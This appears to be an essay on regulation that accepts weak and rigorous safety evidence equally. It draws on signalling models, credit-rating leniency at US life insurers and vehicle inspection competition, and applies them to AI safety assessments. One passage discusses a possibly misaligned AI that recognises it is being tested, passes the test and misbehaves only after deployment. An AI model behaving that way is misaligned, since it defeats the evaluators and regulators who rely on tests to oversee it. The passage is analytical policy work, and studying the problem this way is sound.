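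Unsafe developers would move because they still expect to gain from the rigorous test. With no weak test and no bonus, an unsafe developer expects 0.20 × 100 − 6 = 14, which is better than staying out, so all 300 apply and 60 pass. A fee above 20 would deter them, but it would cost each safe developer more than 14 extra. A penalty of just over 17.5 for failing would also deter them, and would cost a safe developer less than 1 on average. Another possibility is a licence whose value depends on the test results.

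### Should the regulator offer a choice at all?

*Designing the Optimal Menu of Tests* (Hancart, 2022) studies a regulator that must accept or reject an applicant who knows its own quality and always wants to be accepted. The regulator decides which tests to offer, and the applicant picks one. If only one type of applicant deserves acceptance, as in the example here, a single well-chosen test is always enough.

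Letting applicants choose their test can help when the best test misjudges some good applicants. In one of Hancart's examples, a university admits everyone who scores high on a standardised exam. Strong students always score high, unsuitable students score high two times in three, and some good students who test badly score high only half the time. If the university lets applicants skip the exam and admits two-thirds of those who do, the good students who test badly gain, and nobody else's chances change. A safe AI system with an unusual design could also test badly and benefit from a choice. But the university still does not treat a skipped exam as equal to a high score.

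Letting a developer choose its evidence is also riskier when the regulator cares about several dangers at once. Hancart finds that offering a separate test for each of two qualities is best if an applicant needs only one, but a single test is sometimes better if the applicant needs both. A model that can help with both hacking and bioweapons is closer to the second case, because its developer could pick whichever test the model is more likely to pass.

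### Spence's condition

The bonus relies on a condition from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how productive applicants are, so they look at schooling, which in Spence's example teaches nothing useful. Less productive workers are worth 1 and spend *y* in money and effort on *y* units of schooling, while more productive workers are worth 2 and spend *y*/2 on the same amount.

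Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip school if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and more productive workers attend if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 meets both conditions, so employers can distinguish the two groups perfectly by their schooling. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) gives the general range, from the pay gap divided by the less productive group's unit cost to the pay gap divided by the more productive group's unit cost. If the two costs are equal, no threshold separates the groups.

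In the AI example, both developers pay the same fee for the rigorous test, so the fee can't tell them apart. Their costs differ because one developer's system is more likely to fail. An audit therefore isn't a useful signal just because it is expensive. A $1 million audit that every system passes wouldn't distinguish between developers.

Spence also describes two stable outcomes in which employers learn nothing from schooling. In one, everyone gets it. With half the workers in each group, employers pay the average of 1.5 to anyone who meets a threshold below 0.5 and 1 to anyone who doesn't, so the schooling is worthwhile for every worker. Equal acceptance comes close to this outcome, since 956 of 1,000 systems have a weak pass.

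In the other outcome, employers expect so much schooling that nobody gets any. They never meet an educated applicant, so experience never corrects their beliefs. Rigorous AI evidence could remain unused in the same way, because customers and courts cannot learn how much it is worth if no developer files it.

### Lizzeri's certifier

Someone has to decide to offer the two tests, which the model has so far taken as given. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, asks what a certifier would choose to reveal after learning the quality of a seller's product. In the class of markets Lizzeri studies, a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

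*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) gives an example in which a certificate with no content sells. Each seller has some chance θ of having a high-quality product, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and earns θ² if buyers know that chance. Without a certifier, buyers assume a chance of one half, so every seller earns 1/4. Suppose a certifier then offers a meaningless certificate for 1/4. If buyers treat a seller without one as the worst type (θ = 0), that seller earns nothing. Sellers might as well pay, so the certifier keeps the entire 1/4 and buyers know no more than before.

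Under equal acceptance, the law penalizes developers without a certificate, as buyers' suspicion does in that example. Such a developer loses 100 whatever its customers think of it. If only one assessor sold the weak test, it could raise its fee from 1 to almost 9 without losing safe developers to the rigorous test, so part of the benefit meant for developers would go to the assessor.

Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, though people usually fear the opposite. That result depends on buyers paying more for products that look better once the information is out. When the main reward is a fixed legal benefit, competing assessors have much less reason to offer detail.

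### When crowding out should fail

**If buyers see and value rigour**, any extra they pay after a rigorous pass works like the bonus. In the example, safe developers switch to rigorous evidence once that extra exceeds 8.4, less than a tenth of what the law offers, so crowding out is easily reversed for them. Procurement is one place where customers might pay it. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit credentials can set a developer apart there, particularly with governments and regulated industries, and that a shared audit would spare customers from evaluating each system themselves.

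Gill and Sgroi (2005), in *Sequential Decisions with Tests*, go further and find that sellers prefer a tough test whenever buyers know how tough it is, because passing it impresses buyers more and failing it does less damage. Bad sellers also choose the tough test, so the choice reveals nothing, but the result is still informative. Equal acceptance removes both legal advantages of the tough test, since a pass on either test is worth 100 and a failure on either is worth nothing.

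*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) is less encouraging. Its sellers face the same trade-off, but those with more attractive offerings go to friendlier certifiers. Gill and Sgroi, discussing an earlier version of the model, explain that a seller picks the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade users. Users have no unfavourable information of their own that passing a tougher test could outweigh, so the seller gains nothing from extra toughness. If that is closer to how companies buy AI, informed customers would require some minimum level of rigour but wouldn't push it much higher, and that minimum would be lowest for the most popular models.

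There is some field evidence that buyers reward a visible certificate. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein found from eBay UK data that the "top rated seller" badge helped sellers most in categories where few others had it, and helped more in competitive markets and for sellers with short track records. A weak AI certificate that 96% of applicants obtain would presumably earn a developer very little from customers, while a rare and rigorous one could earn a new developer a good deal. However, eBay badges are much easier to understand than AI audits.

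**Liability falls on the developer.** Suppose a developer must pay *L* in damages if its unsafe system is approved. Once *L* reaches about 99, a developer that knows its system is unsafe doesn't seek approval, because it can no longer profit even by using the weak test. Liability then removes the unsafe systems without anyone paying for rigorous evidence, and safe developers keep using the weak test.

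Liability encourages rigorous testing when developers are unsure whether their systems are safe. A developer that knows only that 70% of systems are safe expects a payoff of 94.6 − 0.27*L* from the weak test and 66.5 − 0.06*L* from the rigorous one, so it prefers the rigorous test once *L* exceeds about 134. But this fails if the regulatory benefit is a defence against liability, because passing the weak test then removes the damages that would have led the developer to choose the rigorous one.

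Safety investment also depends on which company in the supply chain pays for failures. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one language-model provider and several competing firms that build on its product, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. In the main version, only the agencies bear the losses when the chatbot gives bad legal advice. Competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, while the provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment.

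The opposite can happen in the model from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), in which a regulator sets minimum safety levels before one provider and one specialist firm bargain over how to share revenue. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. Neither model includes tests of unequal rigour, and Tsoy's covers ordinary errors rather than catastrophes, so both are only indirectly relevant to crowding out.

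**The developer needs the information.** Finding a fault early can be worth more to the developer than a certificate. If 30% of systems are unsafe and the rigorous test catches 80% of those, it finds a fault in 24% of the systems tested. A fee of 6 is then worth paying if each early discovery saves more than 25.

But the developer doesn't have to file that result. It can run the rigorous test privately, fix what it finds, and submit the weak test to the regulator. Rigorous testing would then continue under equal acceptance, but the public record would still consist of weak evidence. A regulator that counted only filings would overestimate how much equal acceptance reduces rigorous testing, and customers who rely on the filings would be as badly informed as if that testing had stopped.

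### If the developer doesn't know its own type

The developer in the example knows whether its system is safe, but real developers often don't. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink inside companies and pressure on safety teams to sign off in time for a launch. New models can also surprise the people who built them.

A developer that knows only the 70% average needs a bonus of about 39 to choose the rigorous test, compared with 8.4 for one that is certain its system is safe. Yet the outcome is better when developers know only the average, because the larger bonus leads all of them to take the rigorous test, and only 60 unsafe systems get through instead of 270. For AI, using tests to discover what nobody knows seems more important than using bonuses to sort developers by what they already know.

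Certifiers may have little reason to learn more than sellers already know. In Celik and Strausz's model, sellers partly know their own quality, and a monopoly certifier offers them a menu of tests at different prices. The certifier designs the menu so that each seller's choice reveals everything the seller knows. But it limits new testing even when testing is free. If it offered doubtful sellers a more informative test, confident sellers would be tempted to take that test too, because they are more likely to pass. The certifier would then have to lower the confident sellers' price to keep them from switching. In some cases it does no real testing. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulation should encourage certifiers to gather new information.

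More precise tests aren't always better, however. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, study sellers who don't know their product's quality before testing and can hide a bad result. A monopoly certifier with a very precise test charges so much that only some sellers buy it, and buyers can't tell an untested seller from one hiding a bad result. A coarser test that groups all the poor results together can lead every seller to get tested and disclose the result, which leaves buyers better informed overall. Consistent with this, they note that only about half of US municipal bonds carry a credit rating, while the coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. This is an argument for simpler AI tests where testing is voluntary, but it has less force where the law requires a test or caps the fee.

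### If developers can try again

The example assumes fixed pass rates and one try per developer. If an unsafe system had an independent 20% chance of passing the rigorous test on each try, it would have a 59% chance of passing at least once in four tries. Retries are less of a problem if the test finds the same fault every time, and they are welcome if the developer fixes the fault between tries. They are worse if the developer trains the system to pass without fixing the fault.

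The bonus also works less well if developers can hide failures. Suppose a developer that fails the rigorous test can take the weak one without disclosing the failure, and there are no other second chances. An unsafe developer that starts with the rigorous test expects 0.20(100 + *B*) − 6 + 0.80 × 89, or 85.2 + 0.2*B*. It expects 89 if it goes straight to the weak test, so a bonus above 19 would draw it to the rigorous test first. The top of the safe range therefore falls from 375 to 19.

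Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, describe this pattern among academic journals, which rarely publish the names of rejected authors. Authors submit to better journals first and try lesser ones after a rejection. Readers come to suspect that papers in lesser journals are rejects, which gives authors even more reason to start at the top. Under equal acceptance, such suspicion has no legal effect, because a system that passes its second-choice test still gets the full benefit. Publishing failed tests wouldn't change that by itself. The top of the range returns to 375 only if a weak pass stops counting once a system has failed the rigorous test. Publication also may not help customers. In the model of Farhi and colleagues, compulsory disclosure helps sellers as a group and can leave buyers less informed.

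### If the rigorous test doesn't work

The bonus depends on the 20% figure, which could change if the AI system recognises that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI. If the evaluator doesn't deploy the AI, both get a payoff of 0. If the AI is deployed and takes its preferred action, it gets 1, and the evaluator gets 1 or −1 depending on what that action is. In a well-designed evaluation, the AI can't tell whether it is being tested or is already deployed, so it can't wait until deployment to misbehave.

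That condition is hard to meet when a model like GPT-5.2 can label nearly all conventional test transcripts as tests. Suppose half of the unsafe systems recognise the rigorous test and pass as often as safe ones do, and developers can't tell which systems these are. The pass rate for unsafe systems rises from 20% to 57.5%. If every developer takes the rigorous test, a system that passes then has a 79% chance of being safe instead of 92%, and the top of the bonus range drops from 375 to about 65. A regulator that had set the bonus at 100, well within the original range, would now be giving developers of unsafe systems an incentive to take the rigorous test, which most of them would pass.

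## Credit ratings that regulators must accept

American insurance regulators have relied on private assessors for decades, so some of the worked model's predictions can be tested against their records. The regulators accept credit ratings as evidence. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default on a bond. The regulatory benefit of a better rating is a lower capital requirement for the insurer that holds the bond.

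Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and lower grades. Most grades have plus and minus versions, and each step on the scale, such as from A to A−, is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "high yield".

A life insurer has to hold capital against each bond in case the bond loses money. The required amount, as a percentage of the bond's value, is called the capital charge. An insurer with a $100 million bond rated BBB sets aside about $1.5 million, less than half of what it would need if the bond were rated BB+ or BB, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. The insurer can pay the capital it saves from the higher rating to its owners or use it to grow.

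The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, uses a fixed table to convert ratings into charges. If an agency on its approved list has rated a bond, the NAIC's own analysts normally don't review it. Drexler and Polacek (2026) point out in *Market Knows Best* that because the analysts must accept the rating, the charges are only as accurate as the agencies.

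### Why an agency might stop investigating

A high rating is evidence that a bond is probably safe, and it also gives investors regulatory relief for holding the bond. In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) find that if this relief is large enough, the rating agency stops gathering information about bonds and sells high ratings only for the relief they bring. A simplified version of their model with two types of bond shows why.

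Suppose 100 firms want to sell bonds to fund one project each. Fifty projects are good and create 10 in value each, and fifty are bad and lose 8 each. The agency can find out which are which at a cost of 1 per bond. Investors buy only highly rated bonds and know how the agency works, and the agency's fees capture everything that firms and investors gain. Each high rating also brings regulatory relief worth *y*.

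| Agency's policy | Value of funded projects | Relief | Cost | Agency's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate, and rate only the good bonds highly | 500 | 50*y* | 100 | 400 + 50*y* |
| Rate every bond highly without investigating | 100 | 100*y* | 0 | 100 + 100*y* |

Without relief, the agency earns 400 if it investigates and 100 if it doesn't. The two policies are equally profitable when *y* is 6, and above that the agency earns more by rating everything highly. In general, the threshold is the loss on a bad project minus the ratio of the cost of investigating to the share of bad projects, here 8 − 1/0.5. If investigating cost 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 4, so the agency stops investigating at a lower *y* when securities are harder to evaluate.

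The investors in this example know that once the agency stops investigating, a high rating gives no information about the bond. They pay what an average bond is worth plus the value of the relief. Informed buyers could prevent crowding out in the worked model, but they don't help here, because they are paying for the relief. The harm falls on the people the capital requirement was supposed to protect, such as an insurer's policyholders.

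Below the threshold, more relief can make ratings either more or less informative. Suppose the agency can choose how accurate its test is, and the test is equally accurate for good and bad bonds. If 70 of the 100 bonds are good, raising the accuracy by 10 percentage points gives high ratings to 7 more good bonds and takes them away from 3 bad ones. The agency then has 4 more high ratings to sell, so more relief gives it a reason to make the test more accurate. If only 30 bonds are good, the same change adds 3 high ratings and removes 7, which leaves the agency with 4 fewer to sell, so more relief gives it a reason to make the test less accurate.

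In both cases the number of high ratings rises, which matches the general result Opp and colleagues prove. By the same logic, a modest legal benefit for passing an AI assessment might improve assessments if most systems are safe and worsen them if most are not. The example has only one rating agency, though, and competition could change the result.

The theory was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. In an earlier summary of the work, Harris, Opp and Opp note that about 60% of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans and sell claims on them, had AAA ratings, compared with 1% of corporate bonds. Banks had to hold five times as much capital against a BBB+ security as against an AAA one. CDOs were also hard to evaluate, and the agencies seem to have put little effort into modelling the mortgages behind them. These facts fit the theory, but the 60% figure doesn't prove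 that ratings were too high. A CDO pays its senior investors first, so their claims are safer than the underlying loans, and issuers designed those claims to reach AAA. Even if the ratings were too high, the agencies could have made honest mistakes about house prices.

### Private letter ratings

Life insurers provide a better test, because their regulators changed the size of the relief while still accepting the same ratings. The studies focus on private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the issuer or a small group of investors. A private rating carries the same capital charge as a public rating of the same grade, although outsiders can't see it or compare it with the agency's other work.

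Insurers have legitimate reasons to use private ratings. A company that borrows from a handful of investors has little need for a public rating, and insurers say that privacy protects sensitive information. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (2026) adds that private credit suits life insurers because they generally hold assets to maturity. This lets them collect the extra interest, or "illiquidity premium", that investors demand for hard-to-sell assets.

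Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to a Columbia Business School study reported by Institutional Investor. Drexler and Polacek also find a tenfold increase, to $478 billion. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* that average use of private ratings rose among insurers of every size between 2020 and 2024. By 2024, six insurers had private ratings on more than half of their bonds by value.

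Smaller agencies do most of this work, mainly Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones. In July 2025 the Senate Banking Committee asked Egan-Jones about reports that roughly 20 analysts had graded more than 3,000 private credit investments, or about 150 each. Gschossmann and colleagues also cite research that found Egan-Jones's ratings were biased towards optimism.

According to International Monetary Fund figures that Institutional Investor reports, the big three agencies (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while specialised agencies went from about 2,000 to about 7,000. The big three's share fell from a third to an eighth because the specialised agencies rated more, so the counts don't show that lenient agencies drove the big three out.

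In Gschossmann and colleagues' data, only about 0.1% of publicly rated bonds switch to a private rating in a given year. So if private ratings are replacing public ones, this happens mostly when insurers choose which new bonds to buy. The counts can't show how much the big three would have grown without the smaller agencies, or whether the smaller agencies are less rigorous.

### From 6 capital charges to 20

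Until 2021, the NAIC's table had only six charges. Every bond from AAA to A− carried a charge of 0.39%, so an insurer could buy A− bonds, which pay more interest, and hold no more capital than for AAA bonds. Earlier research had found that insurers favoured the riskier bonds within each category. To stop this, the NAIC replaced the six charges with 20, nearly one for every rating, starting with the filings for the end of 2021.

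| Rating | Charge before | Charge after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| A− | 0.39% | 1.02% |
| BBB− | 1.26% | 2.17% |
| BB+ | 4.46% | 3.15% |
| BB− | 4.46% | 6.02% |

The reform made capital requirements follow the reported risk much more closely. It also changed how much an insurer could save with a lenient rating. On a $100 million bond, the savings work out as follows:

| Lenient rating | Capital saved before | Capital saved after |
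| --- | --- | --- |
| A− bond rated AAA | $0 | $0.86 million |
| BB− bond rated BB+ | $0 | $2.87 million |
| BB+ bond rated BBB− | $3.20 million | $0.98 million |
| BB− bond rated BBB− | $3.20 million | $3.85 million |

Under the old table, a lenient rating saved capital only if it moved a bond across one of five boundaries. Under the new one, almost every notch saves capital, so leniency is worth more for most bonds. It is worth less for bonds just below an old boundary, because a one-notch lift across it, such as from BB+ to BBB−, now saves less than a third as much as before.

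The reform graded the benefit by the assessment's result, regardless of the assessment's quality. An AAA rating from any approved agency, public or private, still earned 0.16%. The bonus in the worked model, by contrast, rewarded developers for passing a tougher test, however they might have scored on an easier one. An AI law would repeat the insurers' reform if it capped liability in 20 steps according to a safety score and accepted that score from any licensed assessor.

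### The insurers with the most to save

Gschossmann and colleagues tested whether the reform pushed insurers towards private ratings. They calculated how much each insurer's average charge would rise under the new table if it kept the bonds it held at the end of 2020. The average rise was 0.15 percentage points, but it was much larger for insurers that held many of the riskiest bonds in each old category. If insurers wanted private ratings only for privacy, those facing larger rises would have had no special reason to buy more private ratings.

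More exposed insurers did buy more privately rated bonds. For each standard deviation of exposure (0.16 points), an insurer raised the privately rated share of its bonds by 0.77 percentage points after the reform, about half the earlier average share of 1.57%. Insurers with little spare capital responded nearly four times as strongly as the others, though that difference is less certain statistically. Before the reform, the privately rated share had not been growing faster at more exposed insurers, but the data include only four quarters from that period.

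Another explanation is that these insurers wanted the higher interest on illiquid bonds and the private ratings were incidental. Gschossmann and colleagues tested this by separating private ratings from private placements, which are bonds sold directly to selected investors. About a fifth of privately rated bonds are publicly placed, and many private placements have public ratings. Exposed insurers bought more bonds with private ratings, whether or not the bonds were privately placed. Their purchases of private placements with public ratings rose less, and the increase was not statistically significant. That estimate is imprecise, so demand for illiquid bonds could still explain some of the shift.

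The reform accounts for only a small part of the growth in private ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2024 it had created $33.3 billion of extra demand for privately placed bonds with private ratings, about 8% of all the privately rated bonds that life insurers held. The estimate leaves out publicly placed bonds with private ratings, but even if including them doubled the total, most of the growth would have other causes, such as the rise of private credit.

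The extra demand also made firms more likely to issue private debt if the exposed insurers already held their bonds. The likelihood rose by about 14% for each standard deviation of exposure.

The study had to measure leniency before it could determine how much real risk the reform removed. It compared privately and publicly rated bonds from the same firm in the same year, adjusting for features such as collateral and maturity. The privately rated bonds had capital charges 1.94 percentage points lower. When a bond switched from a public rating to a private one, its charge was 1.76 points lower.

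A firm's privately rated bonds might be safer than its other bonds in ways the adjustments missed, but probably not by much. Investors should accept noticeably lower interest on much safer bonds, and the study found no significant difference in yield within the same firm.

The more exposed half of insurers appeared to cut their average charge by 0.115 percentage points between 2020 and 2024, measured with the new table throughout. After correcting for lenient private ratings, Gschossmann and colleagues estimate the real cut at about 0.06 points, roughly half as much. In their more careful regressions, leniency cancels between 27% and 54% of the measured improvement. The reform probably still made portfolios somewhat safer, but after the correction the improvement is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

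### How lenient private ratings are

Privately rated bonds pay more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same rating. Drexler and Polacek, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, measure the difference at 1.26 percentage points after adjusting for other features of the bonds. That is about the difference in interest between publicly rated bonds at A− and those at BBB−, three notches lower. If the extra interest only compensated investors for a higher risk of default, private ratings would be about three notches too generous.

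But some of the extra interest compensates investors for bonds that are hard to sell, and a rating is only supposed to predict default. Drexler and Polacek found that when an insurer sold the industry's entire holding of a bond, the price implied about 0.47 points more interest for a privately rated bond than for a comparable publicly rated one. Illiquidity could explain more than a third of the 1.26 points. Part of that illiquidity may come from the private rating itself, since a buyer who can't see or doesn't trust the rating will offer less.

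Among bonds bought between 2020 and 2024, the default rate was 0.5 percentage points higher for privately rated bonds than for publicly rated bonds with the same rating, equivalent to about one notch of leniency. The gap was 1.3 points, or about three notches, in the safer-rated half of the sample, and there was no clear gap in the riskier half.

These estimates depend on only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds and 172 among publicly rated ones. Drexler and Polacek also count a bond as defaulted once an insurer reports it in the NAIC's lowest category. If a lenient agency is slow to downgrade a failing bond, the count might miss it, and the true gap could be larger.

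Investors seem to recognize the extra risk in privately rated bonds. When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds that paid similar interest when insurers bought them, private ratings no longer predicted extra defaults, which suggests that prices already included the risk. When S&P rates an insurer and is uncomfortable with another agency's rating of a bond in the insurer's portfolio, it makes its own assessment, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025). The NAIC's table did not allow for such an adjustment, even though the insurers' filings contained the interest rates. This is Gresham's condition again, because the law required regulators to ignore a known difference in quality.

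The results also complicate the idea that assessors are stricter when the user of the evidence pays them. Earlier research generally found that investor-paid ratings were more conservative than issuer-paid ones. Drexler and Polacek argue that this reverses when the investor is an insurer that wants a lower capital charge. Changing who pays therefore helps only if the new payer wants an accurate rating more than the benefits of a favorable one.

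The two studies differ on when the reform began to affect insurers. Drexler and Polacek measure exposure with insurers' 2017 portfolios, because the NAIC had already proposed the finer charges by then. They find that large exposed insurers were using more private ratings as early as 2018, and that the effect peaked in 2021 and had vanished by 2025. Gschossmann and colleagues find no effect before the reform and a growing one through 2024. If large insurers responded early, the second study's comparison, which starts in late 2020, misses part of the response.

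Drexler and Polacek suggest that tighter rules on private ratings explain the later decline. But total holdings kept rising, so less exposed insurers may have caught up. An insurer's 2017 portfolio also becomes a poorer guide to its incentives over time.

### The Columbia study and KBRA's reply

*Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi at Columbia, measures leniency in a third way, by counting impairments, the write-downs insurers make when they no longer expect to recover what they paid for a bond. The Royal Gazette reports that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be impaired as publicly rated bonds of the same grade, although the rate was below 1% over a period that was fairly good for borrowers. The difference is equivalent to two or three notches. Agencies also downgraded the privately rated bonds less often, although their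 higher impairment rate should have led to more downgrades.

KBRA, which sells private ratings, replied in June 2026 with *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing* (Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt, 2026). It objects that an impairment is an accounting decision, not a default, and that the study counts a one-dollar write-down the same as a multimillion-dollar one. The evidence is strongest for high-yield bonds, which KBRA puts at about 10% of privately rated holdings, yet the study's capital estimate assumes that every private rating is two notches too high. The data also don't show which agency rated each bond. Morningstar similarly objects to treating all the agencies alike.

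Some of these objections are fair, but other evidence partly weakens them. Drexler and Polacek used defaults instead of impairments and still found private ratings lenient, though in safer-rated bonds, while the Columbia study's clearest results are for high-yield ones. Gschossmann and colleagues also find private ratings too generous for investment-grade bonds. The studies agree that private ratings are lenient on average but disagree about which ones, perhaps because losses are rare and each study measures them differently.

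Without the agencies' names, researchers can't tell whether agencies lowered their standards to win business or whether agencies that had always been lenient attracted more clients. The first explanation would mean that competition had corrupted assessors, as some studies of vehicle inspectors suggest. The second requires only that insurers choose the agencies that suit them. A regulator would also need the names to know whether to discipline one agency or change the rules for all of them.

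KBRA mainly argues that the problem is small. The Columbia study estimates that accurate ratings would require the industry to hold roughly $4 billion more capital, which Cox and colleagues calculate is about 0.5% of life insurers' capital. But insurers hold more than eight times the required minimum, so the $4 billion is between 4% and 5% of what regulators require. Using a separate method, Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that lenient private ratings lower the industry's required capital by about 4%.

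An error of that size would not threaten the industry. But an industry average reveals little about the insurers that have private ratings on more than half of their bonds, compared with about a tenth for the industry. A lenient rating also helps an insurer most when its capital is close to the required minimum, and Gschossmann and colleagues found the strongest response among insurers with the least spare capital.

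### The NAIC's attempt to check the agencies

The NAIC's own evidence of leniency came from a study of 109 securities that its analysts had rated and that later received a private rating. The private ratings were three notches higher on average, the Royal Gazette reports. The gap was larger for smaller agencies, according to Gschossmann and colleagues. The NAIC published the study in June 2024 and retracted it in May 2025 after the industry objected, saying the study needed more editorial work. As of June 2026, it had not published a new version.

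The three-notch average is a poor estimate of how lenient private ratings are in general. An insurer that already has a rating from the NAIC's analysts has little reason to pay for a private one unless it expects a better result, so the 109 securities were probably the ones where the two ratings would differ most. The analysts could also have been too strict. The study is more useful as evidence of ratings shopping, because it follows the same security from one assessor to another. The Columbia study found the same pattern. When a bond moved from the NAIC's analysts to a private rating, upgrades were more than four times as common as downgrades.

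From 2019, the NAIC required insurers to prove that a private rating existed. From January 2022, it also required them to submit the agency's report explaining the rating, but it did not enforce this until the end of 2024. An insurer that can't supply the report and doesn't ask the NAIC's analysts to rate the bond must now treat the bond as equivalent to CCC, with a charge of 23.8%.

Since 1 January 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have been able to challenge a rating that they think misjudges the risk unreasonably. They can compare it with other agencies' ratings of similar bonds, carry out their own analysis, or check whether the bond pays more interest than others with the same rating. Comparing interest lets regulators use what investors already know, but they must interpret it carefully because some of the extra interest compensates investors for holding a bond that is hard to sell,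 even if its rating is accurate. AI regulators would have no such market price to consult, which makes back-checks more important for them.

A challenge corrects the rating of one bond, and the agency can go on rating others as before. The NAIC is therefore also developing a due diligence framework to assess the agencies themselves, under which it might bar those whose ratings are persistently wrong. In June 2026 the framework was still a proposal open for industry comment. The data in all three academic studies end in 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether the power to challenge ratings has made agencies stricter.

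## Competition among inspectors and auditors

The studies of private credit ratings couldn't show whether agencies had relaxed their standards or insurers had found the agencies that were always lenient. Vehicle inspection records identify both the car and the station, so researchers can separate these explanations by checking whether the same station becomes more likely to pass the same car once a rival opens nearby.

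Under vehicle inspection laws, certificates from all licensed stations are equally valid. All the stations are supposed to run the same official test, so a driver gains no legal advantage by choosing a strict one.

### How clients push standards down

Inspection stations are under pressure to pass cars because a driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs and may go elsewhere next time. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that New York drivers were 11% less likely to return to a station the year after it failed them. Most stations there also repair cars, so they lose much more than the test fee when a driver leaves. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of such revenue as gross margin.

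The state fixes the price of the test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price, but they can offer faster service or an easier pass. Once drivers learn which station is lenient, an honest competitor loses the owners of the worst cars and must either become lenient too or accept less business.

Car inspectors can be lenient without taking bribes. Earlier research that Bennett and colleagues cite found that undercover investigators rarely caught individual inspectors taking bribes, and that inspectors who changed jobs soon passed cars at their new station's usual rate. This suggests that leniency is mostly station policy.

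### Two stations in one town

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) models this pressure with two car inspection stations that have equal capacity and charge the same regulated fee. Each station either tests honestly or passes every car. Drivers know which station is lenient, and they weigh the repairs they would avoid there against its longer queue. Cheating costs a station *c* per car, which is the chance of getting caught times the penalty.

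Suppose the town has 300 drivers and the fee is $24. If both stations behave alike, each gets 150 drivers. If only one cheats, the honest station keeps a share of 2*γ*/(*l* + 4*γ*), where *l* is the total number of inspection lines and *γ* measures how much drivers dislike queues, relative to the highest expected repair cost. With two lines and *γ* = 1, the honest station keeps a third of the drivers, or 100, and the lenient one gets 200. One station's earnings, after expected penalties, are then:

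| Expected penalty per car | Both honest | Only this station cheats | Only its rival cheats | Both cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | $3,600 | $3,800 | $2,400 | $2,850 |
| $7 | $3,600 | $3,400 | $2,400 | $2,550 |
| $9 | $3,600 | $3,000 | $2,400 | $2,250 |

If the penalty is $5, each station earns more by cheating, whatever its rival does, so both cheat and each earns $750 less than if both had been honest. If the penalty is $9, each station earns more by being honest, whatever its rival does. Between $6 and $8, each station does best by copying the other, so the town could end up with two honest stations or two that cheat. A station that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of cheating will cheat if the penalty is below about $6.86.

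No size of penalty leads one station to be honest and the other lenient, because cheating against an honest rival is profitable only if the penalty is below $6, and staying honest against a lenient rival is profitable only if it is above $8. This makes enforcement harder, since officials can't find a cheating station by looking for an unusual pass rate.

If one company owned both stations, it would have no reason to cheat, since all 300 drivers would have to use it. Its employees could still sell passes without its knowledge. With many competing stations, the prediction is less clear, because a station that cheats shares the extra drivers with many others, and some stations may again earn more by being honest.

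### What happened in Chile

Chile's government decides through public tenders how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area. Inspection stations can't repair cars, sell parts or advertise. Between 2015 and 2024, the government let more firms into 13 local markets outside Santiago, at different times. Barahona and colleagues compared these markets with 49 others, using over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. They followed each car by its licence plate and looked at how the existing stations' decisions changed.

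After a competitor entered, the chance that a car passed at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Pass rates for the smog check and the safety check each rose by about 5 points. About 90% of cars had passed the smog check before, so its failure rate fell by about half. Pass rates began to rise about two quarters before the new station opened. Existing stations knew a rival was coming, and they may have wanted a reputation for easy passes before it arrived.

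So the stations changed their behaviour. It is harder to prove that they became lenient rather than just less harsh, because the study has no back-checks and stations without competitors might have been failing good cars. But a car that failed in a one-firm market was 10 percentage points more likely to pass the following year, which suggests that failures led to real and lasting repairs.

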